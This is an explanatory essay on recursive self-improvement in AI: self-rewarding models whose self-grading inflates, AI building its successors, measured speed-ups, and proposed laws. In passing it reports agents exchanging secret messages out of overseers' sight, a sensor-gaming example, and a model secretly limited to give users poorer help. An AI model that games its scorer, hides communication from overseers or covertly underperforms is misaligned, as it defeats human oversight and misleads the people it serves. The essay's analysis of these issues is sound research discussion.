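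*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role for the same model, which compares its own judgements and is then trained to prefer the better ones. The starting model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. On a test with GPT-4 as an outside judge, its win rate against a reference model rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, after correcting for answer length.

Meanwhile, the model's marking became too generous. After two rounds of training, its average mark for answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Since the original model still produced those answers, the rise had to come from the marking. When the model compared two of its own judgements, it preferred the one with the higher mark 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. If nearly every answer gets close to full marks, the marks do little to identify the best one. The model's agreement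 with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last.

GPT-4's verdicts suggest that the model really did improve for a few rounds, so a judge doesn't seem to need to be a separate model. A separate judge also isn't necessarily accurate. When the researchers tried a larger, separate model that specialised in scoring answers, the win rate after one round was lower, 24.6% compared with 27.9%, perhaps because that judge favoured long answers.

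### When checking is easier than answering

Self-judgement can help if a model is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633 is fairly hard, but checking that 89 and 97 do is easy. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this difference the "generation-verification gap" in *Mind the Gap*. In their experiments, a version of the gap grew with the computing power used for a model's initial training, so larger models may gain more from judging themselves.

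*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a positive gap as

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n) > \text{Acc}_{\text{gen}}$$

The right side is how often a single answer is correct. The left side is how often the model is correct when it writes $n$ answers and selects one.

A simple way to select is by majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. If it makes three independent attempts, the majority is right with probability

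$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

So the vote is slightly better than a single answer, and the model can learn from it. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and training on the vote would reinforce the model's mistakes. With more possible answers, the vote can still help when the model is right less than half the time, if the wrong answers are scattered.

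*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a similar kind of self-judgement, in which the reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ depends on how likely the model already was to give it:

$$r(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Training on this reward makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. As a simplified example, if each round squared the probabilities and rescaled them to add up to 1, an answer's probability would rise from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether the answer was right or wrong.

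*R-Zero* (2025) shows how learning from a model's own judgments can go wrong over time. It describes two copies of one model. The first writes questions that the second can answer only some of the time, and the second learns from them, using its most common answer to each as the label. This raised one model's average maths score by 6.49 points without human labels. But the labels became less accurate as the questions became harder. The method favours questions on which the model is unsure, and majority votes are less reliable there.

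*AERO* (2026) reports the same problem in another system. By the fifth round of training, only 35.06% of the majority-vote labels were correct. A more elaborate method, in which the model challenged its own answers, remained much more accurate than the vote, but its accuracy also fell. Liu, Feng and colleagues warn that models sometimes make their answers worse when they try to correct themselves without outside evidence.

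A small amount of outside evidence can help a lot. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a model that started with correct answers to easy questions and then labelled harder ones itself. Its labels improved over three rounds. With true labels for only 10% of the data, it did better on maths than a model trained in the ordinary way with all the labels.

A model can usefully judge itself when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, when its mistakes aren't all in the same direction, or when some reliable answers are available to correct it. It will have more trouble judging whether a research project will still look important in five years, which may be as hard as thinking of the project.

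### What judging costs

Testing every change can use more tokens than the work the agent is supposed to do. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this by giving agents a series of tasks and counting all the tokens they used, including those used to improve themselves. The paper compares six methods, using two models on two sets of programming tasks. These are the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 89 command-line tasks.

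| Method | What it changes | Tests its changes first? | Tasks solved | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | – | 69.7% | 186 |
| ReasoningBank | Memories | No | 69.7% | 199 |
| EvoSkill | Skills | Yes | 71.9% | 899 |
| RRSI | Harness | Yes | 74.2% | 606 |
| Meta-Harness | Harness | Yes | 77.5% | 763 |
| Simple notes | One short note | No | 78.7% | 215 |

After the agent finishes four tasks, the simple method shows the model any failures and asks it to revise a note of at most 2,048 tokens. The agent then uses the new note without testing it. In all four combinations of model and task set, this did at least as well as the three methods that tested their changes, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Testing accounted for 75% to 94% of the tokens those three methods used for self-improvement. In the runs in the table, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest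 its old versions and 182 million on the tasks.

The tests may have been too small to be very useful. For the runs in the table, each check used only four recent tasks. Suppose the current agent solves 70% of tasks and a new version solves 80%. If the results are independent, the new version will score higher on four tasks only about 47% of the time, and the current agent will score higher about 22% of the time. Meta-Harness switched only if the new version scored higher, so it would often have rejected a real improvement of this size.

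The note-taking agent relied on the benchmark's own tests to determine which tasks it had failed, and it used those failures to revise its note. Its success therefore doesn't show that an agent can do without a judge altogether. The agent saved money by not testing each revision separately. This is sensible for a note, which usually does limited harm if it is wrong and can be revised after the next failure, but it would be much riskier for a change to the code that the agent uses to edit itself. Zhang, Li and Wang also tried only one order of the command-line tasks and didn't repeat their runs, so the small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

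### Separate, protected or just reliable?

Some of the best judges are outside the AI. A proof checker such as Lean tests each step of a proof against fixed rules, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The rules of Go determine who won, and AlphaGo Zero needed no other feedback. A robot that drops a cup learns something about its grip without a model to grade the attempt. Evolution had no judge in the usual sense, since organisms that survived had more chances to reproduce.

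Most current systems use simpler outside judges. Tan and colleagues, who built MetaRSI, found that 69% of the self-improving systems they reviewed check their results against an answer key or a test. These systems don't have to contain a dedicated subsystem for judging. Even a judge inside the AI can share all of its parts with the rest of the system, as in the self-rewarding models. Recursive self-improvement only requires a signal reliable enough to judge the changes being considered.

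The signal used to judge an AI's changes needs protection because it can become unreliable once the AI can influence it. Even physical measurements have this problem, since an AI receives them through instruments. A heating system whose only goal is to make a thermometer read 20°C could succeed by warming the thermometer and leaving the room cold. The more an AI can change, the more its developers need to protect the scorer, the data and the logs, but they can do this with access permissions instead of a new part. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. This would be a separate, protected judge inside the AI, but they propose it for safety rather than as a requirement for improvement.

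A permanently locked judge keeps its mistakes, such as the scoring bug that AIDE² repaired, and agents can outgrow a fixed test, so someone or something has to revise the judge from time to time. Zhou, Yang and colleagues would test a new judge much as they would test a new improver. They would use the same outside evaluation to compare the systems that result from using the old judge and the new one. An AI could design the new judge and run most of this test itself, as long as it couldn't alter the final evaluation.

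## Where does the improvement happen when companies use AI to build AI?

People at AI companies decide which new models to train at full scale and release, but they now give their existing models much of the other work of building a successor. The improvement appears in the successor rather than in the model doing the work.

### One round of model-building

Suppose a company wants its next model to be better at long programming tasks. A researcher asks agents running on the current model to look for a better mix of training data. The agents suggest several mixes, write the code to prepare them, train a small model on each and compare the results. The researcher checks the comparison and picks a mix. The company later uses that mix, along with many other changes, in a large training run. If the new model does well in tests, it replaces the old one in the researchers' tools, and the next round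 begins with better agents.

People, agents and ordinary software share the four jobs in this round.

| Job | What the current model does | What people and other software do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing changes | Suggests some experiments and code | People set the priorities and choose among the ideas |
| Applying them | Writes the code, starts experiments, repairs failures | The training program sets the new model's weights |
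| Judging them | Analyses results and reviews code | Tests score the new model, and people decide which results to trust |
| Keeping them | Adds code to the company's shared collection | People decide whether to scale up, release or stop |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes much the same division of work. According to AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

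The old model's weights don't change during the round. It contributes by programming and analysing data, which it also does for customers outside AI research. The training process is a dedicated improver, but it is outside the model. The round doesn't require a part inside the model dedicated to self-improvement. A company may well train a model to be especially good at AI research, and that training might produce specialised structures in the weights, as ordinary training produces induction heads, but the round would work the same way without them.

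The outside improver can also get better. The training program is code, and Claude already writes most of the code at Anthropic. Claude also does some of the judging, as an automated reviewer that reads each proposed change to the company's code before it goes in. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai.

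### Drexler's research process without a self

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described an arrangement like this in 2019, before language models could do much of the work. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he preferred to start from how developers produce AI, through research and development, and to think of AI systems as services that each perform a limited task. He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that rewrites itself.

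His account of recursive improvement goes roughly like this:

1. AI research consists of tasks, such as collecting data, suggesting designs, and training and testing models.
2. Developers can automate these tasks bit by bit, with AI services suited to each.
3. Better AI technology provides better services for AI research, which speeds up the research.
4. If the services eventually cover every task, the technology improves recursively, even though none of the services improves itself.

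Drexler contrasted this with "self-improvement internal to opaque, unitary agents". In his model, the ability to improve AI belongs to the research process as a whole, much as the ability to make cars belongs to a factory and not to any single robot in it.

He also thought that standard definitions of superintelligence confused learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. AI developers can separate the two. For example, a translation program can work all day without learning anything, while a different process collects users' corrections and trains the next version on them. So a highly competent product doesn't need to contain any machinery for learning, and that machinery doesn't need to be part of anything that acts in the world.

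Critics mostly doubted that this arrangement would last. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler and published comments on it in 2019, thought the ideas were important but was sceptical about many of the conclusions. A central worry was that general agents would outcompete collections of services. Someone has to divide a project among the services, pass results from one to the next and notice when the plan no longer makes sense. If people do this, they slow the work down, and a company that hands the whole project to one capable agent will overtake theirs.

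In a 2016 essay about why "tool" AIs tend to turn into agents, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that choosing actions is useful for thinking as well as for doing things in the world. A system that can decide which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem will learn more than one that waits for someone to give it data. On this view, AI research is one of the jobs where an agent should have the biggest advantage.

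Another worry is that a full set of services might amount to an agent anyway. If one service plans, another carries out the plan and a third checks the result, removing the people who connect them leaves a system that pursues goals by itself.

So far, Drexler and the critics have each been partly right. Drexler expected improvement to take place in a distributed process, with the product separate from the machinery that trains it, and the leading companies work this way. The critics were right about general agents. Companies use the same general-purpose model for nearly all research tasks, rather than a separate narrow service for each, and give it whole tasks that last for hours or days. The only remaining separation is between the model and its training process, and people still make the biggest decisions.

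### How much of the work agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still make the main decisions, including when to scale up, pause or release a system.

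In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's account of a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, reports that the figure rose from half a day at the start of the year to nearly six days by late November. It also reports that agents completed almost half of the several-hour research tasks without human help, and that OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its models to receive that rating.

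*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these workdays measure how long agents run, not how much they discover. An agent that spends eight hours on an experiment a good researcher would have skipped still adds a full workday to the total.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs, in an attempt to measure who is in charge of the work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation.

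The scale, from the research group Epoch AI, runs from 0 (AI plays no part) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). In August Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work had reached level 5.

The 26% by itself can't explain a very large speed-up. If that part of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, researchers would get through

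$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as much. Any bigger gain has to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

Google DeepMind publishes less about this. It has two thresholds for AI research, one for models that speed it up and one for models that automate it. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which the forecasting company FutureSearch quotes, marks both as "not reached". Each company sets its own thresholds, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini is worse at AI research than its rivals.

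### Good at experiments, weaker at choosing them

Anthropic gives each new model the same research engineering test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI as much as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could make it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

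This test comes close to measuring whether later generations are better improvers, since every model starts with the same code and the same goal. They clearly are, at least for this one kind of improvement. The test doesn't show how much earlier models contributed to the progress between generations, because human researchers also did a lot of that work.

Claude can also design experiments when someone else has chosen the problem. In another project, Anthropic asked whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't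 transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next seems harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion 64% of the time. In a repeat of the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. So Claude would be a useful second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but these results don't suggest that it should replace one who is doing well.

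*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern from two case studies. Agents worked for six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected the research in both cases.

The evaluation group METR found the same split in November. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic reported in June that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast, though getting harder to measure. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated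 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One explanation is how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check each answer, as in mathematics and programming. Rewarding a model for choosing a research direction that proves useful a year later is much harder. If this explanation is right, the models lack practice with good feedback, which a self-improvement module wouldn't provide.

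Anthropic also argues that choosing problems well may matter less than it seems. Big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest of the work to Claude. This is plausible, but the work that people keep then limits how fast the whole process can go. Anthropic has already found that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

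### Has the loop made progress faster?

Good agents could still make little difference if other things held research back. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. But a commenter on a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, pointed out that if coding had taken half of everyone's time, and every advance needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise must mean that some of the extra code is for less valuable projects or replaces some of the other work.

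Staff estimates aren't very reliable either. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that its results provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate this kind of speed-up.

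Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and let it interview staff, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that the company's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The speed-up was likely between about 1.3 and 3 times. METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

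Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated what a doubling would require. Better methods and more computing power both improve models. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units while computing power grows at its old rate, better methods have to contribute three, so research on methods must go three times as fast. But this research also needs computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses, its speed depends equally on labour and computing:

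$$\text{speed} = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing for experiments}}$$

If only labour increases, it has to increase ninefold to triple the speed. Cotra's range was 4 to 9 times, but she raised her estimate to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A tenfold increase would be as if everyone at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day outside. Staff informally gave a similar figure, about 12 times.

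If METR is right, this is better evidence of recursion than any of the harness experiments, where researchers struggled to show that a later agent was better at making improvements than the original. In this case, the gains from earlier rounds seem to have sped up a whole company's research, even though no one built a self-improvement module into Claude.

Few people can check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up and the analysis of bottlenecks. The pace may also have picked up at first for reasons other than AI. Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Mythos Preview, and no lasting change in the rate.

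A doubling of speed at Anthropic is consistent with the failures in the two case studies because the agents had different tasks. In the case studies, they had to answer a paper's central question by themselves, while at Anthropic people supply many of the ideas and agents test them much faster than before. A company can therefore have a working feedback loop before any of its models can run that loop alone.

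### Whose "self" is it?

Claude Mythos Preview may have helped build its successor, but doing so didn't make it more capable. Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on whether "self" means an individual model or a lineage of models that each help make the next, and writers differ on this.

| Source | What counts as recursive self-improvement | Do today's company loops count? |
|---|---|---|
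| Anthropic | An AI designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously | Not yet |
| AISI | AI research becomes fully automated, with no need for human intervention | Not yet |
| Ord | AI helps to build better AI, even if people do almost all the work | Yes |

Treating the lineage of models as the thing that improves fits Good's argument, which still works if people switch off each machine when the next is ready. It also fits what people are worried about. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop in which AI systems do research and help build better successors, enlarging a workforce that companies can copy at will. Years of progress might then happen in months, and the results would be just as hard to cope with if each individual model had stayed the same.

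Model names also make the boundary between one model and the next look clearer than it is. If a company trained the same weights a little more every night, most people would say that one AI was improving. They would probably call it a replacement if the company trained a new network from scratch every six months. But a company can do almost anything in between, such as training an old model further and giving the result a new name. It would be strange if the danger, or the need for a dedicated subsystem, depended on which description people found more natural.

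The best argument for counting only the individual is that a model that helps train a better one doesn't gain the new abilities itself, just as a mother who gives her daughter an excellent education hasn't educated herself. The successor might also have different goals. Omohundro's argument that an AI would want to improve itself, and Salib's that it might refuse, both depend on whether the AI regards the improved system as itself. Anyone predicting what an AI will choose to do therefore needs a reason to think that the models in a lineage share goals before treating them as a single agent.

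When a company uses one model to build the next, people have a chance to examine the new model, change it or decide not to use it. An AI that rewrote its own weights while it worked might not give them that chance. Using the same name for both processes could hide one of the main safety advantages that companies now have.

Counting a lineage of systems as self-improving might include far too much. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and those computers then ran better design software. If any contribution to a successor is enough, the semiconductor industry was recursively improving itself long before modern AI. Anthropic and AISI avoid this by requiring full automation, but their definitions exclude a loop that still involves a few people and makes progress several times faster.

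Some definitions avoid the word "self" and depend instead on what is improved. Turing Post distinguishes agents that improve their own prompts, tools and memory from true recursive self-improvement, which would improve the process of building models, including the data, architectures and training methods. Oddly, this definition excludes those agents, although they are the clearest cases of a program changing itself. It would include a fully automated AI company even if none of the company's models ever changed itself.

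It seems best to study the lineage of models when asking how fast AI will improve, and the individual model when asking what goals a particular AI has or whether people can still step in. For the lineage, the important question is how much research would slow if the company had to go back to an older model. If it would hardly slow, the models are just products of the research. If METR's estimate is about right, Anthropic would lose much of its current speed by going back.

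Recursive self-improvement doesn't require a dedicated part inside the model, whether the "self" is a lineage of models or an individual model. The lineage already has a training process outside the models, and each model only has to be good at research. An individual model would need some way to change its own weights, but it could use the same outside training process if it had permission to run it. The two cases would differ mainly in who controls that process.

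## Can self-improvement be prevented by leaving a part out?

If recursive self-improvement needed a special part inside an AI, developers could leave that part out. They could then sell an AI that writes software or designs medicines without worrying that it would start an intelligence explosion. An inspector could check the design for that part before anyone switched the AI on, without having to predict how the AI would behave.

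Leaving a part out of an AI can't entirely prevent self-improvement, because the training process that improves today's models is outside them. But it might still close or slow some routes to self-improvement.

### An AI built not to improve itself

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to create, describes one hoped-for scenario in which people build the first extremely powerful AI from algorithms they already understand, and it does not modify itself much. Its advantage comes from something else, such as a very large cluster of computers. The entry's example is an AI that works out how proteins fold and then builds nanotechnology. Without rewriting itself, AI has since learned to predict how proteins fold.

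Such a design was supposed to make several safety problems much simpler. One is reflective stability, meaning that an AI keeps its goals and safeguards when it changes itself. Another is ensuring that an AI's goals still refer to the right things after its picture of the world changes. Limiting dangerous abilities would also be easier, since an AI that doesn't change itself is more likely to stay as it was when people tested it.

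The proposal assumes that people continuously monitor the AI's processes and every problem it is trying to solve. Arbital uses the example of calculators to explain why good intentions aren't enough. People can't change how their brains do arithmetic, so they built machines that do it differently. An AI that couldn't modify itself might also build outside tools to do some of its thinking, as Omohundro's argument would predict. The people monitoring it would have to notice this and might miss some cases.

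Companies have struggled to monitor their AIs this closely. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. The press release argues for a ban, so its example is an alarming one, but a delay of nearly two weeks still falls far short of continuous monitoring.

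The "known-algorithm" condition is also hard to meet. Developers know the algorithm that trains a neural network, but they often don't know what methods the trained network uses. In-context learning, for example, arose in language models without anyone designing it.

In the comments on the entry, one person argued that there is no meaningful difference between an AI modifying itself and AI systems designing AI. On this view, a non-self-improving AI is just an inefficient AI, and developers would have to coordinate so that no one gained an advantage by using a more efficient one. A second person replied that the important question is whether people still understand the result. Ordinary training improves a network without changing the algorithm beyond recognition, whereas algorithms designed by an AI might be very hard to follow. This second person thought the proposal would matter only if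 a well-resourced organisation could avoid AI-designed algorithms without falling behind smaller rivals.

That condition looks hard to meet now. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, a company that stopped using AI to improve AI would lose much of its speed.

### Four things to leave out

Suppose a company asks a capable coding model to speed up the training of its next model, which would otherwise take 100 days. The coding model finds that the chips spend a fifth of their time waiting for data. It rewrites the program that loads the data, which cuts training to 80 days. It then makes the arithmetic 1.6 times as fast, which cuts training to 50 days.

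The company can use the time it has saved to train a better model. Anthropic calls gains like these "compute multipliers", according to a company video that the programmer Willison (2026) transcribed. With a multiplier of 4, 100 units of computing power can train a model that would previously have needed 400. The multipliers also combine, so the two changes in the example give

$$1.25 \times 1.6 = 2$$

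If the better model then finds the next multiplier more easily, the improvement is recursive. The company could try to prevent this by leaving out any of four things.

| What the company leaves out | What this prevents | Can the model still speed up training? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates during use | Lasting changes to the weights from work on the job | Yes |
| Access to its own code | Edits to its own harness or weights | Yes, if it can edit the training program |
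| Lasting memory | Notes that build up from one session to the next | Yes, but it may repeat some work |
| Skill at AI research | Useful work on AI | No |

Keeping the weights fixed wouldn't change the example, because the model uses skills it already has. Fixed weights would rule out methods such as SEAL and sleep, and would prevent a model from editing its own weights while in use. But most commercial models already have fixed weights, and AI companies still use them for research.

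The effect of denying the model access to its own code depends on which code the ban covers. If it covers only the model's weights and harness, the model can still work on the program that trains its successor. A ban on all the code that trains or runs the company's models would prevent more work, such as a project in which one of Anthropic's Mythos models got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days. According to Willison's transcript, adding a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, and this time Claude wrote or adapted almost all the kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip.

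Even the wider ban has a gap. An engineer could describe the delay to the model without showing it any of the company's code, ask for a fast data-loading program, and install the program it writes.

Without lasting memory, the model would forget by the next session that it had found a delay, and it might waste a day testing an idea that had failed the week before. But the faster program would still be in the company's files, so the next session would start from there. To remove everything the model had learned, the company would have to throw away the model's code and reports, which would defeat the purpose of asking for them.

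Only leaving out programming skill would stop the self-improvement in the example outright, but that is also the hardest part to leave out. An engineer who can find out why chips are waiting for data can probably also find out why a bank's payments are slow. A company could remove every paper about neural networks from a model's training data and still get a model that could fix the delay. If it also removed the programming skill, the model would lose much of what customers pay for.

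A model with fixed weights, no access to its own code and no lasting memory could still contribute to recursive self-improvement, but only if someone else gave it tasks, ran the code it wrote and kept the results. AI companies are willing to do this, so the restrictions would do little to stop a company from automating its research. They would, however, make it much harder for a model to keep improving itself after people told it to stop.

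### Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5

A company can restrict the use of a skill instead of removing it from a model's weights. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Willison quotes the announcement from the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic said that recent models could accelerate their own development, so it would make Claude less effective at requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Its examples included software for the main stage of training, systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of AI chips.

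According to the system card, Anthropic could apply the limits by altering the prompt, pushing the network's internal activity in a chosen direction while it worked, or training a small number of weights to change its behaviour. It would not tell users when it did so. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Most of the anger was about the secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the announcement "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Their complaint has some force, because a researcher whose experiment failed could not have known whether the idea was bad or Claude had deliberately given poor help.

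Anthropic agreed to change this policy within days. In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it would make the limits visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison would have preferred that Anthropic remove the limits, but the company did not say it would.

The limits may also have affected work that Anthropic had no reason to stop. The Next Web (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 was giving it worse help with GPU inference (running trained models on graphics chips). Inference uses many of the same techniques as training.

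Errors like this are hard to avoid when the target is rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests really are attempts to build a leading model, and that a filter catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags just one in 5,000 of the other requests, it will flag about 200 innocent ones:

$$\frac{200}{100 + 200} \approx 67\%$$

The filter would affect 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic estimated, and two thirds of its flags would be mistakes. Anthropic's real error rate could be much lower or higher.

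Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made a more basic objection, which Willison also quotes. The limits applied to customers, while Anthropic kept using its best model for its own research. Howard suggested the opposite rule, that everyone except the company with the best model may use it to develop leading models. He said this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but another company could use the best model to build a better one and take the lead. Howard doesn't actually want to slow AI down. He was arguing that a company that does should start with itself. He was right that the limits, which might have slowed Anthropic's rivals, didn't affect Anthropic's own research loop, in which Claude already did much of the work.

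### Rules about designs, activities and results

Laws could likewise regulate design, activity or results. A rule about design would ban or require a feature of the AI, such as weights that can change during use. A rule about activity would restrict what people use an AI for. A rule about results would limit how capable an AI may become, regardless of how it gained its capabilities.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, mostly restricts AI by what it can do. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke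 the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes the list of six traits. The first is the ability to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the traits. The ban would cover deployment inside a company, which would close the gap that Howard pointed out.

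The coding model that halves training time might well have this trait, even with frozen weights, no memory and no access to its own code. Another trait is closer to a rule about design. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as a system's capacity to modify its own functions. Read broadly, that would include an agent that adds a line to its own prompt, but it could also be read to include only systems that can change their weights, in which case it would exclude the coding model.

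Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use, because its sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". This seems a fair reading, though it may not trouble sponsors who want a pause anyway. The objection shows how hard it is to write a narrow ban on this skill, because a ban on models that could greatly speed up AI research comes close to a ban on the best coding models, including those nobody uses for AI research.

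In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican support. But when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the September bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a rule on how companies use AI. He opposes a general pause but wants a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds the next without human intervention or understanding. He points out that companies have used AI for years in mundane parts of the process, such as writing code to filter data, so a law has to draw a line somewhere between such uses and full recursive self-improvement. He suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60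 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend this period.

None of these proposals is law. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that the Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar's narrower ban is still only an idea for legislation. A California bill, SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, includes a wait like Amodei's. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note that the bill doesn't yet set its length, and that companies could avoid the wait by using smaller models for their research.

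| What the rule restricts | Example | Would it stop the coding model? | What an inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | No weight changes during use | No | The weights |
| Activity | A wait before a new model works on AI | Only until the wait ends | What people and agents use the model for |
| Results | No model that can greatly speed up AI research | Yes, if the speed-up is large enough | What the model can do |

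### How much time a wait would buy

A company can keep using its old model during the wait, so it loses less than the full waiting time. If the new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $W$ days costs about

$$W\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of progress at the new speed. With a 75-day wait and a new model that doubles the speed, the loss is 37.5 days. The wait matters more when new models arrive quickly. It adds little to a round that takes a year, but a lot to one that takes a month.

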